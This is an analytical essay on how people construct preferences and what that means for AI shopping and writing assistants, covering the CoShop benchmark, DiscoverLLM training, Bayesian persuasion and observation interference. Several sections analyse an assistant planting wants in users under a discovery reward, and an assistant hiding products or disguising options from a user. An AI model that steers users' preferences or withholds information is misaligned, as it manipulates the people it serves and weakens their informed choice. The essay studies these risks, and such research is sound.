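Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between bets of nearly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

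Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Over six pairs, the answers divided like this:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic think someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds affect her decision more.

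Random errors around a single preference can't produce this table. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for error rates that would fit it and found none. An assistant that asked these students to choose would conclude that 51 per cent of them prefer the safe bet, while one that asked for prices would conclude that 12 per cent do. Under the noisily optimal rule, asking more questions of the same kind would only make each assistant more confident in its own figure.

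In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long and careful instructions, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed this out, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how he could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely, and two refused to change anything.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research that followed. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, 87 per cent of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, allowed for 13 possible objections, and still got the reversals. Other economists eventually made the reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to Plott's later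 argument that practice reveals people's underlying preferences, though few people buy hiking boots under those conditions.

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He credits Payne, Bettman and Johnson with the idea of an "adaptive decision maker", who uses whatever shortcut suits the task. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. A hiker may know that she wants dry feet and no blisters without knowing how wide her boots should be.

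### What this means for an assistant that asks questions

An assistant that asks a customer what she wants will usually get an answer, even if she had no preference beforehand. If the question helped form her answer, repeating it will seem to confirm a preference that the assistant suggested. Asking the question in a different form is more informative, because contradictory answers show that she hasn't settled the matter.

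Slovic says that he, Gregory and Lichtenstein advised designers of surveys that put a price on wetlands or clean air to act as architects, openly helping people build a view they can defend, rather than as archaeologists digging for one. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) discussed what the psychology implied for AI systems that ask people about their preferences. But according to *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), most AI shopping assistants, and most tests of them, still assume an expert who can state all her preferences when asked.

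### Boots for a beginner

Saracay and colleagues propose a different model of the user, called CoPref (short for "co-constructed preferences"). Their example is someone who asks an AI agent for hiking boots and gives her size, budget and favourite colour. She is new to hiking, so she doesn't know that boots can run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs, the ridges on the sole, affects which terrain she can safely walk on. She therefore can't tell the agent what lug depth she wants.

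In the model, F is the set of features that might matter to her, and x* is a target item, the pair of boots she is really looking for. For each feature, she prefers the value that x* has. Her preference state Sₜ is the set of features she has formed a preference about by turn t of the conversation. An expert's preference state contains all of F from the start, while a beginner's starts small and grows. At the end, she judges the agent's suggestions using only the features in her preference state.

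How a feature gets into that state depends on its type. CoPref borrows three types from information economics, where researchers classify a product's features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them:

- **Search features**, such as price and size, need no further information. She can state a preference as soon as the agent asks.
- **Experience features** need examples, because she knows what she likes only when she sees it. Boot width could be one, if comparing a narrow pair with a wide pair makes her realise which she wants.
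- **Credence features** need technical knowledge. Lug depth could be one, because she has to learn what lugs do before she can have a view on them.

| Type of feature | Clarifying question | Example product | Technical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | unlocks it | unlocks it | unlocks it |
| Experience | no effect | unlocks it | no effect |
| Credence | no effect | no effect | unlocks it |

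The agent also has to mention the feature. A photograph of a wide boot has no effect on the simulated customer unless the agent's description includes the width.

Suppose the agent recommends five pairs of boots, all in her size, budget and preferred colour. If she has no other preferences, she has a one in five chance of picking the target. If she has learned that she wants wide boots and only two pairs are wide, her chance rises to one in two. Knowing about lugs may then let her choose between those two.

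Shoppers have long had difficulty describing experience features. *The Consumer Product Selection Process in an Internet Age* (2001) presents collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked, as a way around this problem. Collaborative filtering predicts a shopper's preference, whereas a CoPref agent has to help her form one.

### Twenty-five people and a sweater

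Saracay and colleagues tried the idea on 25 people recruited by word of mouth, only seven of whom said they knew sweaters very well. The participants imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help and answered questions about ten features, from price to shoulder style. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation.

Every participant asked for help at least once during the ten questions. Fourteen asked for only one kind, and 11 asked for both. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for everyone.

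This is reasonable evidence that questions alone aren't enough, although some people may have asked for examples out of curiosity. It is weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because any written answer counted as a preference, nobody bought a sweater, and no comparison group got the same question twice without help. Everybody who asked for examples of a feature seems to have seen the same ones. If one group had seen mostly V-necks and another mostly polo necks, a difference in their answers would have shown that the examples shaped preferences and didn't just reveal them.

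### The benchmark

CoShop, the accompanying benchmark, tests AI agents on simulated customers who follow the CoPref model. There are 100 customers for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each has the history of a real person, and the target is usually the last item which that person bought or rated highly. A clothes customer starts with preferences on about four of 37 relevant features, and a film customer on fewer than two of 88. Each test has four stages:

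1. The agent talks with the customer for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show her up to ten items.
2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly on its own.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. She picks one, using only the report and her preference state.

The pair succeeds if she picks the target. Saracay and colleagues call the success rate "team accuracy" because the agent has to find the item and she has to recognise it.

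| Model | Released | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |

No model exceeded 56 per cent in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received all the customer's preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them in a conversation of up to five turns. It therefore had more trouble learning what the customer wanted than finding an item to match.

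Part of that drop comes from having to ask at all. Saracay and colleagues also tested customers for whom every feature was a search feature, so the agent could learn about any of them by asking. GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent with these customers and 27.7 per cent with CoPref customers. The drop from 57 to 27.7 per cent is the better measure of how much an agent's performance suffers when it treats a beginner as an expert.

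All five models are at least eight months old. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, but nobody appears to have published CoShop scores for them. The oldest model in the table has the best average, so newer models won't necessarily score higher, even if they search better.

### Two ways to fail

Saracay and colleagues give two reasons a customer may miss the target even when the agent has recommended it. The report may omit features or contain errors about them, or she may not have formed the preferences she needs to tell the five items apart.

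To separate these, they repeated the final choice, replacing the agent's report with a complete description of every item. This raised accuracy a good deal with gpt-oss-120b, but only a little with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. Accuracy rose further when they also gave the customer her full set of preferences. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences explained most of the gap. A fully informed customer also picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first, so an agent can do better by teaching her than by choosing for her.

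But most failures happen earlier, during the search, because a customer with underdeveloped preferences can't tell the agent about features she hasn't considered. When GPT-5.2 searched for clothes, its report left out the target in 35 per cent of cases, and the customer overlooked the target in only 9 per cent. Averaged over the three catalogues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it out 68 per cent of the time, and customers overlooked it 4 per cent of the time.

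The transcripts show how the agents wasted their turns. GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask the customer to confirm something she had already said. In 35 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the customer asked for more detail about an item and the agent repeated what she already knew. In 47 per cent of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the customer items that didn't exist.

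Although their instructions summarised the three types of feature, none of the models gave technical explanations unprompted, so they unlocked no credence features. This matters more for clothes, where about a quarter of the relevant features are credence features, than for films, where a tenth are. About 80 per cent of film features are experience features, which the models could have unlocked by describing their examples more fully.

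Saracay and colleagues tested that remedy by replacing the descriptions the agent gave during the conversation with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the share of preferences the customer had formed by the end from 44 to 61 per cent, and team accuracy from 36 to 46 per cent. Giving the agent the customer's purchase history didn't help, and GPT-4.1 mini's average fell to 24 per cent.

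The improvement from fuller descriptions may not carry over to people. A simulated customer can form a preference about any experience feature in a description, however long. A person who reads dozens of facts about a cardigan will forget most of them and may stop reading. Saracay and colleagues object that the expert model rewards agents for bombarding users with questions, but their model could reward agents for bombarding users with descriptions. The limit of ten items per conversation only partly prevents this.

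### Customers who can't name a budget

CoShop needs to know which features each customer can talk about, but the shops' records don't include that. Saracay and colleagues infer it from what she bought. For each feature, they compare how common the target's value is in the catalogue with how common it is among her purchases:

s = log₂(share of the catalogue / share of her purchases).

If s is below −1, she buys that value more than twice as often as its share of the catalogue would suggest, and the feature counts as a search feature for her. If s is 1 or more, or she has never bought that value, it counts as a credence feature. If s is in between, it counts as an experience feature.

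Suppose 10 per cent of the clothes are blue, and the customer's target item is also blue. If 30 per cent of her purchases were blue, she can say that she wants blue. If 10 per cent were, she needs to see something blue first, and if only 4 per cent were, she needs a technical explanation before she can want it.

The formula measures habit, which is a poor guide to what someone understands. Price is the paper's example of a search feature, but the formula classifies it as one for only 14 of the 100 clothes customers, so the other 86 can't state a budget when the agent asks for one. It also classifies the name of a book's author as a credence feature for every reader. In the sweater study, by contrast, people said for themselves what help they needed, and they rarely asked for explanations, and mostly about a few technical features such as shoulder style. Some of the agents' failures on CoShop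 may therefore come from not explaining things that a real customer already knows.

The simulation adds errors of its own. The model gpt-oss-120b plays the customer and also identifies the features that each of the agent's messages refers to. In a check, it interpreted 94 per cent of items correctly but only 74 per cent of questions, so an agent may have asked a good question and received no credit for it.

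### A target fixed in advance

CoPref bases its argument on the psychology of preference construction, but its customers discover their preferences. The target x* and a customer's preferred value for every feature exist before the conversation starts, and the agent affects only which of those values she becomes aware of. She reports the same preference whether the agent shows her three narrow pairs of boots and one wide pair or three wide and one narrow, and whether it asks her to choose or to name a price. The model would therefore not produce the systematic preference reversals seen in the students in 1971.

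In terms of an assistance game, θ is fixed and the customer sees only part of it. Learning is easier here than in the assistive bandit, because one mention of a feature reveals her true preference without noise. A real hiker, though, may like the feel of a boot in the shop and hate it after ten miles.

Once a CoShop customer has formed a preference, she never forgets or revises it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their customers easier to help. Simon and colleagues (2008) describe research in which people changed their preferences while making a decision. An agent helping such a person would have to notice that her answer from turn one no longer held at turn four. The confirmation questions that waste GPT-5.2's turns on CoShop might then be useful.

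*AcCoRD* (August 2026), a shopping benchmark, lets its simulated users' preferences change somewhat. Users can have "triggered" preferences for niche options they wouldn't have thought of unprompted. They can also start out wanting something no product offers and fall back on another value when the agent fails to find it. But the researchers write these changes into each user beforehand, starting from a real product, so the agent's choice of examples can't lead the user to want anything else.

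The fixed target also has a practical drawback, because CoShop records a failure if the agent finds a jumper that the customer would have liked better than her last purchase. She was willing to buy that item, but it isn't necessarily the best of the 37,570 for her, and she may have returned it.

### Accuracy without a target

For some features, the right choice doesn't depend on the conversation. Boots that are too narrow for a hiker's feet will hurt no matter which examples the agent showed her. But she may not have a colour preference until she has seen a few pairs.

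Researchers could find out which features a customer has settled preferences about by having her shop twice, some weeks apart, with different examples and differently worded questions. If her answers about a feature agree, the assistant's accuracy can be measured as usual, but if they differ, its score depends on which conversation the researchers treat as the standard. In the 1971 experiment, choices and prices agreed in only 54 per cent of cases, so an assistant that matched one perfectly would often have been wrong when judged against the other.

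Researchers could also ask her after six months of walking whether she would buy the same boots again. This would pick up blisters, which CoPref can't. But she would know nothing about the boots she didn't buy, and she might have grown fond of a mediocre pair. If Fischhoff and colleagues are right that people derive specific preferences from more basic values, researchers could also check the boots against those values. She wanted dry feet and no blisters before she used the agent, and she can judge later whether she got them. Several pairs would probably pass this test, so it wouldn't show which of them was best for her.

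Slovic suggests judging the process instead of the outcome, and wants the process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who explain treatments to their patients. If a patient forms her preference while the doctor explains, the doctor is helping to construct it. MacLean argues that the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating her, but offers no simple rules for how.

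A fair process would at least require a shopping agent to tell the customer about the features that matter before she chooses. CoShop already measures part of this, as the share of her preferences that she has formed by the end. But an agent could score well by mentioning every feature, while describing each one in a way that favours the most expensive boots. CoPref fixes her preferences, so the slant wouldn't change what she wants, but a real customer might come away wanting the expensive pair.

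## Training a language model to help users discover what they want

CoShop tests existing assistants on customers who can't yet say what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses similar simulated users to train an assistant. In the paper's example, someone asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too formal, but when the chatbot asks what tone she would like, she doesn't know. A very emotional draft feels like too much, and a toned-down version feels too distant. After several more turns, she realises that she wants something personal but restrained. Research on design and writing also describes people learning what they want by reacting to attempts.

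### A tree of wants

Each simulated user has a set of "intents", which are requirements for the finished piece. They form trees that run from general to specific. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". On average, a user has about 27 intents in five or six trees, each covering an aspect such as subject or tone.

A language model builds the trees from an existing story, article or drawing. It lists the piece's specific features and then makes them vaguer in steps, so "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet". The user's most specific wants are therefore features of that piece, much as a CoShop customer's target is an item a real person chose.

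At any point, each of the user's intents is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. She can ask clearly only for the discovered ones, though she can hint at those that are emerging. When an intent is undiscovered, she can say only that something about the animal feels wrong.

After each reply from the assistant, a language model compares the reply with one of the trees, and a fixed rule updates the intents:

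- **Direct match.** If a draft satisfies an intent or a question names it, the intent becomes discovered at once.
- **Near miss.** A related option, such as a dog when the intent is a cat, adds 0.25 to that intent's score. Each intent has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When the score passes the threshold, the intent moves up one state and the count starts again. Otherwise the score carries over to the next turn.

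One near miss therefore has a 25 per cent chance of moving a fresh intent up a state, and three in the same reply together have a 75 per cent chance.

### From an animal to a cat

Suppose a user asks for a poem about an animal. Her threshold is 0.4 for "pet" and 0.6 for "cat".

1. The assistant writes about a wolf. This is a near miss for "pet", but a score of 0.25 isn't enough. She says the animal doesn't feel quite right.
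2. It replaces the wolf with a bear. The score reaches 0.5, so "pet" is now emerging, and she asks for a smaller animal.
3. It writes about a dog, and she discovers that she wants a pet. The dog is also a near miss for "cat", but its score is only 0.25. She can ask for another type of pet but can't say which.
4. It asks what type of pet she would like. The question doesn't name a cat, so nothing changes, and she can't answer.
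5. It offers opening lines about a rabbit, a parrot and a cat. One match is enough, so she discovers that she wants a cat and can now ask for one.

A first draft about a cat would have revealed both intents at once, because the simulator checks the more specific intents as soon as a reply satisfies the general one.

### The reward and the training

Each reply earns

newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, length − τ), 1).

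Length is measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and τ is the length allowed without penalty, which was 250 tokens in most of the training and 500 in the last stage. If the reply in turn 5 had 450 tokens and τ was 250, it would earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Turn 2 earns nothing because an emerging intent doesn't count yet. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that uncovers one intent never scores below 0, however long it is.

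Kim and colleagues used 500 Reddit stories, 500 news articles and 500 drawings written in code. In each turn of the practice conversations, two larger models replied to the simulated user. GPT-4o mini had no special instructions, while GPT-4.1 was told to explore options when the request was unclear and to build on one option when the request was clear. The conversation then continued from the reply with the higher reward.

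They then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate the winning conversations. In preference optimisation, they learned to make the winning reply more likely than the losing one. Qwen3 was also trained with online reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several replies of its own and learned from the rewards those replies received.

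### Results with simulated users

The main measure is the percentage of intents the user discovered after five turns. It leaves out intents that either every model or no model uncovered, and counts each emerging intent as half of a discovered one. One of the baselines, CollabLLM, is a version of Llama trained to collaborate by asking follow-up and clarifying questions.

| Assistant | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
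|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with a collaborative prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (Llama, fine-tuning and preferences) | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with a collaborative prompt | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (Qwen, all three stages) | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM beat every baseline in five of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The exception was Llama on articles. Kim and colleagues suggest that DiscoverLLM wasted turns varying conventions that news articles share and that a draft has to meet first.

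Discovering more intents didn't always produce a better piece. At the end, each assistant wrote a final version, and another language model judged how many of the most specific intents that version satisfied. Llama trained with DiscoverLLM scored higher than Llama without that training on drawings (37.0 per cent against 32.5), but lower on stories (28.4 per cent against 30.0).

Training affected when the assistants offered choices. In the story conversations, untrained Qwen revised a single draft on every turn in 91 per cent of three-turn sequences. After fine-tuning alone, it often offered several options or questions turn after turn. The version trained with all three stages mixed the two approaches most evenly and uncovered the most intents. An assistant needs both, since a user who has decided on a pet can then consider which pet.

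DiscoverLLM stayed ahead when different language models played the user, but its lead depended on how much near misses help the simulated user. When Kim and colleagues tripled the weight given to near misses, both average scores rose, but DiscoverLLM's lead over Llama with the collaborative prompt shrank from 7.8 points (48.3 against 40.5) to 2.9 (53.7 against 50.8). Nobody has measured the right weight for people.

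### Why clarifying questions did worse

CollabLLM scored below untrained Llama in all three domains. It was trained on the assumption that the user already knows everything they want but hasn't mentioned some of it, so a question will bring it out. In this simulator, a question such as "what type of pet?" wastes a turn because the user has no answer. Asking "Would you like a cat?" would have worked, but the assistant has to come up with that option itself.

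This result follows largely from the rule about what users can say, so it is weak evidence about people. The collaborative prompt also tells an assistant to always ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Llama mostly did so and got worse, while Qwen offered concrete options and generally improved. None of the baselines had the more exploratory instructions that GPT-4.1 followed when it helped produce the training data. We therefore don't know how much of DiscoverLLM's advantage a better prompt would have achieved without training.

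DiscoverLLM doesn't seem to have become worse at helping people who know what they want. Kim and colleagues tested it with the kind of simulated user used for CollabLLM, who has a finished article in mind. DiscoverLLM's documents overlapped more with the target article than CollabLLM's did (0.274 against 0.214 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Seventy-five people

In a user study, 75 people wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with untrained Qwen, Qwen with the collaborative prompt, or a Qwen version of DiscoverLLM. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for untrained Qwen and 72 per cent for Qwen with the prompt. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, then 21, 20 and 18 people gave those ratings, and DiscoverLLM led untrained Qwen by one person.

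In their comments, participants said that untrained Qwen followed commands but made only minor changes, and that the prompted version wasted time before starting. Some said DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. The study didn't include CollabLLM, so its poor results haven't been tested with people.

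Kim and colleagues also checked their assumption that people never go back on a want once they have discovered it. They found a real reversal in only four of the 75 conversations, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. But the task took about 15 minutes on average, which gave people little time to change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates longer conversations in which the user's intent does change. It takes the final request from an existing data set and creates the earlier ones by working backwards, so the assistant has no influence on what the user finally asks for.

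### Discovered or planted

The reward seems safe in simulation because, as in CoShop, the user's wants are fixed before the conversation begins. The assistant can increase its reward only by uncovering wants already in the tree. Kim and colleagues assume that "the assistant can only surface possibilities that users are already disposed towards". They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form their wants entirely in the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence.

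Because the tree is fixed, the training also can't teach the assistant to avoid steering people. Nothing the assistant does can mislead the simulated user about what she wants, so the training doesn't penalize habits that would mislead a real user. When the assistant offers openings with a rabbit, a parrot and a cat, the two wrong options do no harm beyond adding length, and they may even help as near misses. A real user might pick the cat only because the other two openings were dull. She would then ask for a cat in the same words as someone who had been inclined towards cats all along, and she might also feel that the assistant had anticipated what she wanted.

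This matters more if a company uses the same reward on real conversations. The company would have no tree, so it might count each new specific request as a discovery. Suppose that 30 of 100 users have a latent wish for a particular animal. One assistant offers varied options and says that the choice can stay open. It helps all 30 find their animal, and ten of the other users adopt a suggestion, so the count is 40. A second assistant suggests the same vivid cat to everyone. Only ten users had a latent wish for a cat, but 50 others adopt the idea, so the count is 60. The reward favours the second assistant even though it helped fewer people discover what they wanted. This is an example of an influence incentive.

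Asking users how satisfied they are wouldn't solve this. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to behave more like real ones and to rate each reply privately before responding to it. Such ratings could show that a reply was annoying or useless, but someone may be just as pleased with a want the model planted as with one it helped them discover.

### Specifying, clarifying and discovering

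*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It distinguishes three reasons why a user might leave a detail out of a request, each of which calls for different help. For example, a user might ask for a poem about an animal without saying which animal.

| What is missing | What the user has in mind | Typical help |
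|---|---|---|
| A detail to specify ("underconstrained") | any suitable animal will do | fill in a default that she can edit |
| A want to clarify ("underexpressed") | her own cat, which she hasn't mentioned | ask, or propose a reading for her to correct |
| A want to discover ("indeterminate") | no answer yet, but she would accept some animals and reject others | offer candidates, or explore through open questions |

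Designers build systems for all three cases. Sonora, which creates audio scenes, fills in details such as volume when the user leaves them out. DiLogics, which automates tasks on websites, asks the user to confirm an action when her meaning is unclear. PersonaFlow simulates experts to help researchers develop ideas, and the perspectives that the researchers keep influence the later steps.

But most of the systems stick to one method even when the user's needs change. They tend to show her something and wait for a reaction, even if she already knows what she wants and could have said so. The same method can also serve different purposes. A health chatbot called CASEbot asks open questions to help people turn a vague concern into an experiment they can run on themselves. If this works, open questions can help someone form a want, a possibility that DiscoverLLM's simulator rules out.

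Ram and colleagues classified systems by what their designers assumed about users, because a paper describing a system can't show what its users had in mind. The review therefore shows which problem the designers meant to solve. People who have not yet formed any wants may often end up using a system built to clarify existing ones.

The review and *DiscoverLLM* also interpret a list of options differently. Kim and colleagues treat the list as revealing what a person wants, while Ram and colleagues write that "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent". As with the sweater shoppers, researchers could test this by varying the examples at random. If people given a list of wild animals end up wanting a wolf as often as people given a list of pets end up wanting a cat, the lists are shaping much of what people want.

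### Marking a preference as tentative

Almost all of the 198 systems act on whatever the user says, without distinguishing a tentative wish ("maybe a cat") from a firm one ("it has to be a cat"), though the two call for different responses. Ram and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show a preview for a tentative wish and carry out only firm ones, and that users could mark a wish as provisional.

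DiscoverLLM's "emerging" state records how clearly the user can express a want, not how sure she is that she wants it. She might describe a cat well and still be unsure whether she wants one. Once she has discovered an intent, the simulator treats it as permanent, so the assistant gets no practice with wants she is only trying out.

The systems in the review also seldom record who first proposed an idea. Ram and colleagues cite research showing that after repeated suggestions, people can come to believe that the system's idea was their own. A record would correct that belief, and CoExploreDS, one of the systems, already tracks which parts came from the user and which from the AI. But a record wouldn't distinguish wants the assistant helped the user discover from wants it planted. In DiscoverLLM's simulations, the assistant is often the first to mention the cat, even though the cat was in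 the user's tree from the start.

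## What to tell a learning person: disclosure and Bayesian persuasion

An assistant that leaves every choice to a person can still influence her by deciding what to tell her. The standard theory of such influence is Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge reasons perfectly and knows what the prosecutor wants, but the prosecutor can still get more convictions by choosing which evidence to present. The game has four steps:

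1. The sender commits to a rule that gives the chance of each message in each possible state of the world.
2. Chance draws the state. The sender sees it, while the receiver knows only the prior probabilities.
3. The sender sends a message according to the rule.
4. The receiver, who knows the rule, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what is best for her.

Without the commitment in step 1, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty and the judge would learn nothing. With the commitment, a message can raise or lower the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after each message, weighted by how often that message is sent, average to her prior belief.

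Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) work out the prosecutor's best rule, which is to call every guilty defendant guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants he calls guilty are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60 per cent of defendants. The probability of guilt she assigns still averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

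### A recommendation to go climbing

The receiver could be the woman deciding whether to give up a weekly swim worth 5 for climbing worth either 0 or 8, with her own taste as the unknown state. If she thinks only about this week and believes climbing is good with probability p, she tries it when 8p is at least 5. That requires p to be at least 0.625, so at even odds she goes swimming.

A climbing gym knows whether she would like it and wants her to come either way. It always recommends climbing if she would like it, and does so with probability r if she wouldn't. After a recommendation, her probability that climbing is good is

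0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1 / (1 + r),

which equals 0.625 when r is 0.6. She therefore climbs in all the good cases and 60 per cent of the bad ones, or 80 per cent of the time overall. She gains nothing from the advice. A recommended week is worth 0.625 × 8 = 5 to her on average, the same as swimming. If the gym had simply told her the truth, she would have climbed half the time and averaged 6.5.

The gym has less influence over her when it knows less about her taste. If its prediction of her taste is right 80 per cent of the time, it can recommend climbing in only 41 per cent of the cases where it expects her to dislike it, and she climbs 71 per cent of the time. If its accuracy is below 62.5 per cent, even an honest recommendation won't persuade her to climb. A gym that knows nothing about her taste can't influence her by giving information, because whatever it says is equally likely whether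 or not she would like climbing, so her belief stays at one half. It could point out that a trial would be worthwhile over ten weeks, but someone who thinks only about this week won't care.

### Telling her everything

A sender that wants what the person wants has no reason to make its advice less informative. As in the off-switch game, free information can't lower her expected payoff if she weighs it properly, since she can still do whatever she would have done without it.

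*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant installs software that a woman needs for an experiment. The installation works half the time, and the machine's error log is switched off. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running it would be worth −0.5 on average, so she wouldn't run it. The best assistant switches the log on, even though this reveals its own failures, because she then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.

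### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Emmons and Oesterheld's model is an assistance game in which each player may see only part of the world. An assistant's action is "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person a strictly more informative signal. One signal is strictly more informative than another if she could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the state, but couldn't produce the first from the second in the same way.

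Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant with exactly her goals might still interfere.

The first is to convey something that only the assistant knows. She asks for a list of the available versions of a program and then installs one. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal takes information away, but she can tell from the filtered list which versions will work.

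Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that she knows the assistant's policy and can interpret what she sees accordingly. The filtered list isn't interference by this definition. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. The idea of the proof is that an assistant that garbles her observations could send the clear version instead and let her add the garbling herself.

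With a separate message channel, the assistant doesn't even need to remove anything from the list, because it can show the full list and say which versions work. But Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so they still expect the problem to arise with assistants that can send text.

The second reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics or for general use, and a little about who made its chip, but the assistant doesn't know her preferences. Both of today's computers are general-purpose. If the assistant disguises one as a graphics machine, her choice shows which type she prefers, and the assistant can use this later when it has to choose for her. Because the disguise leads her to choose by type, she may end up with the chip she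 likes less, but this matters little to her.

There is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere, but it needs a code in which she picks the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines", whichever of the two she would rather use today. If she picks the one she likes instead, the assistant has to interfere to do as well. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change this, because she has the information the assistant lacks. If she can send messages too, the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere.

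The third reason is that she makes mistakes. A command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so she values that setting at its average, 4. If she chooses by the noisily optimal rule with β = 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't depend on length. She does better with the summary because, under this rule, she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake, and only the manual tells her when that is the case.

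The advantage is small and depends on how reliable she is. At β = 0.5, she averages 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, because she now needs to know when the stakes are high. An assistant that misjudged β could hide the manual from someone who would have done better with it.

### Five products with hidden qualities

Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that can hide products from a shopper. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The shopper sees one quality of each product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those that look worst to it. The shopper chooses by the noisily optimal rule, using only what she sees. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

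When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. With a more reliable shopper, it had to weigh the information it could convey by hiding a product against what she knew about that product. If the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid made the result worse, but it gained more from hiding products as it knew more.

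Hiding products is still a poor way to communicate. Suppose the shopper never errs and the assistant sees the quality of all five products. Her average result, which can be calculated exactly, is 1.33 if the assistant hides no products, 1.42 if it hides the two worst, and 1.48 if it tells her what it knows.

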